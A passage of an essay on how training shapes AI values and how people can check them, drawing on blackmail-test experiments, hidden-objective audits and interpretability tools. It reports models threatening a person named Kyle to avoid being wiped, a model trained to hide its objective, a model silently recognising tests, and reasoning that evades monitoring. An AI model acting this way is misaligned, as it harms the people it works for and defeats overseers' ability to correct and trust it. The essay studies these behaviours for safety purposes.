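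| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists temptation and discusses the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face temptation | 3 million | About 1% |

The result from the advice is the most impressive, because the advice was so unlike the tests and took so little text. The model trained on it also did better than the others in a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer before training to bring it closer to the constitution, and when the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

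One explanation is that reasons narrow down the values that fit an example. If an AI does its work and never mentions that it could blackmail someone, it may think blackmail is wrong, see no need for it, or have missed the opportunity. If it says that threatening Kyle would be a betrayal, that rules out most of these possibilities. People in the envelope game earn trust by not looking at the temptation, but a learner who sees only examples can't tell a principled refusal to look from inattention.

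The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the answers in the second set differed in other ways too. In one answer that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the AI also decides to document the problem openly and raise it through proper channels. The model may therefore have learned better behaviour as well as better reasons. A cleaner experiment would use the same actions in both sets, adding good reasons to one and irrelevant comments of equal length to the other.

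Descriptions of character may help in a similar way. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends constitutions that describe who a model is. "I am risk-averse" applies in every situation, while "Whenever X, I do Y" applies only when X occurs. The Gemma model showed no benefit until it had been trained on more than about 2 million tokens, and the results for Qwen were weaker.

### Does the reason become the basis of the value?

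A model that has learned to behave well and to give good reasons for its behavior may not be acting on those reasons. It could have learned the two separately, like someone who gave up meat and only later read a book defending that choice.

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also examined whether the models had internalised the constitution or merely memorised it. Models that remembered it better also gave better answers to open questions about their values and blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But the models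 had seen different amounts of text, and seeing more may have improved all three results without better recall causing the other two.

Two other results suggest that the models had not fully adopted the values as their own. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. In one of the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A person who was honest only when addressed by her own name would not seem to have understood why honesty is good.

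Other research shows that a model's explanations can at least stay accurate as its behaviour changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model to explain its behaviour on multiple-choice questions that came with hints. At the same time, it taught the model new behaviour on meaningless text, without any explanations. The model could then explain the new behaviour accurately too. Its explanations were therefore not just recitations, but this does not show that they influenced its behaviour.

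*Self-CTRL* (2026) took the opposite approach and trained models to follow rules the models had stated themselves. The models became more predictable even to an observer who had not seen the rules, whose accuracy rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Training a model to obey a vague rule seems to push it towards ordinary good behaviour rather than anything specific to the rule. In Anthropic's experiments, the reasons may similarly have led the model to draw on what it had learned about decent people in general. That would be useful, but it would not make those particular reasons the basis of the model's values.

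The natural way to test whether a model's honesty depends on the reason it was given is to remove that reason. Researchers could do this with one of the constitutions that Khursheed and colleagues wrote, which derives four rules, including honesty and avoiding harm, from a fifth rule about being good for America. They could tell a model trained on this constitution that lying would serve America better in a particular case. If the model lied, its honesty depended on the reason. If it told the truth, either it had come to value honesty for its own sake or the reason had never mattered to it.

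But a model that lied in this test would hardly be trustworthy. It would value honesty only as a means, so anyone who persuaded it that honesty no longer served its goals could get it to lie. Some models reasoned in a similar way in the blackmail test. Their instructions gave them the goal of serving American interests, and they argued that they had to threaten Kyle because they could not serve those interests after he had wiped them. After training on advice, a model considered the same argument and answered that its goal did not justify every means of achieving it.

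Bernard Williams's account of honesty suggests teaching reasons that connect it with respect or with freedom from manipulation. These reasons explain what is wrong with a particular lie, so they still apply when the lie would be useful. A developer who taught a model only that society needs honest machines would be teaching it what honesty is for, but not what there is to value in honesty itself. For Plato, working out the reasons for an opinion makes it stable, but the wrong kind of reason can leave a value unstable if the reason depends on changing circumstances.

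### Checking without the agent's own account

People may still have grounds to trust an agent that can't say where its values came from. They can observe how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, check whether it keeps its values after reflecting on them, look up how it was trained, or examine its internal workings.

Behaviour in unfamiliar situations is the most direct evidence, as in the coin example, but the situations have to be truly unfamiliar. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. A test also loses much of its value if the agent recognises it. A shop assistant who knew her employer had switched off the camera to test her would leave the money alone whether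 or not she was honest.

Reflection is a limited test of whether a learned value can be trusted. Researchers could ask a model to think carefully about its values before it acts, then check whether it still endorses them and acts on them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models say they hold with those that their answers express. The distance between the two was slightly larger when the models reasoned step by step first (0.1785) than when they answered immediately (0.1685). The models often endorsed benevolence, but their answers expressed it at a rate near chance. Even if a value fully survived reflection, that would show only that it fits the agent's other values, which might have come from the same bad source. Debunking arguments about human values raise the same problem.

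Training records are more useful for explaining a value than for predicting one. Once someone suspects that a model is flattering its users, searching the training data may reveal why. Without a suspicion, it is hard to know what to look for. The records of the cat-loving student contain only numbers, and the records of the agent in CoinRun are accurate but don't show that its goal is to reach the wall.

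In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well auditors with different kinds of access could uncover a language model's hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would score highly. The model was trained on invented documents about reward models' supposed quirks, such as a fondness for recipes that contain chocolate, and was also trained not to reveal its objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three that could study its parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

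This gives some reason to trust outside inspection and to doubt what a model says. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had planted a single objective with a clear trail of documents behind it, and the teams knew there was something to find. A value that emerged from ordinary training might leave no such trail.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's internal activity into ordinary English. One language model writes a description of the activity, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry real information. But the training doesn't reward the description for being true as a reader would understand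 it, so the researchers check important findings by other methods.

Applying this tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An employer would want to know this before drawing conclusions from a test. In separate audits, AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

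Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why such tools have become more urgent. Researchers have often relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A complete account of how a model works has also proved difficult to achieve. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore turned towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic now checks models in service with monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable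 enough to be the main line of defence.

Even a perfect translation would describe only what a model is thinking now, but a value also concerns what the model would want in situations that have not come up. The shop assistant might never have thought about stealing because the camera made it pointless, so reading her mind at the till would not have shown what she would do without it. Inspection is therefore most useful in unfamiliar situations, where it can show whether the agent behaves well because it cares or because it suspects a test.

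Some philosophers think that no amount of such evidence is enough. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training can only select for conditional compliance, because it rewards behaviour that the trainers don't object to, and a model that behaves well only when it expects to be caught earns that reward too. It also cites Marcus Arvan's argument that no finite body of evidence, whether from behaviour or from inspection, could justify believing that a language model is aligned. The paper proposes making the most important wrongs impossible. A model with no access to the company's bank account can't empty it, whatever its values, and the reasons for denying it access are part of the system's design, where people can read and dispute them.

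Arvan's argument seems too strong if it means that we may never rely on a value without conclusive evidence, because nobody has conclusive evidence about the shop assistant's values. Her employer can reasonably trust her with a day's takings after ten good years, especially if the camera was broken for some weeks during that time. He might still want a second signature before she could sell the building. It makes more sense to restrict an agent's actions when a mistaken judgment about its values could do more harm, and when the new situation is less like those in which people have observed the agent.

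Restrictions work best for actions that someone can identify in advance and block. They help little when a model's job is to advise people about their health or marriages, because the model would use the same writing ability to give honest advice or to manipulate. The developer can have other systems check the advice, but those systems also have learned values.
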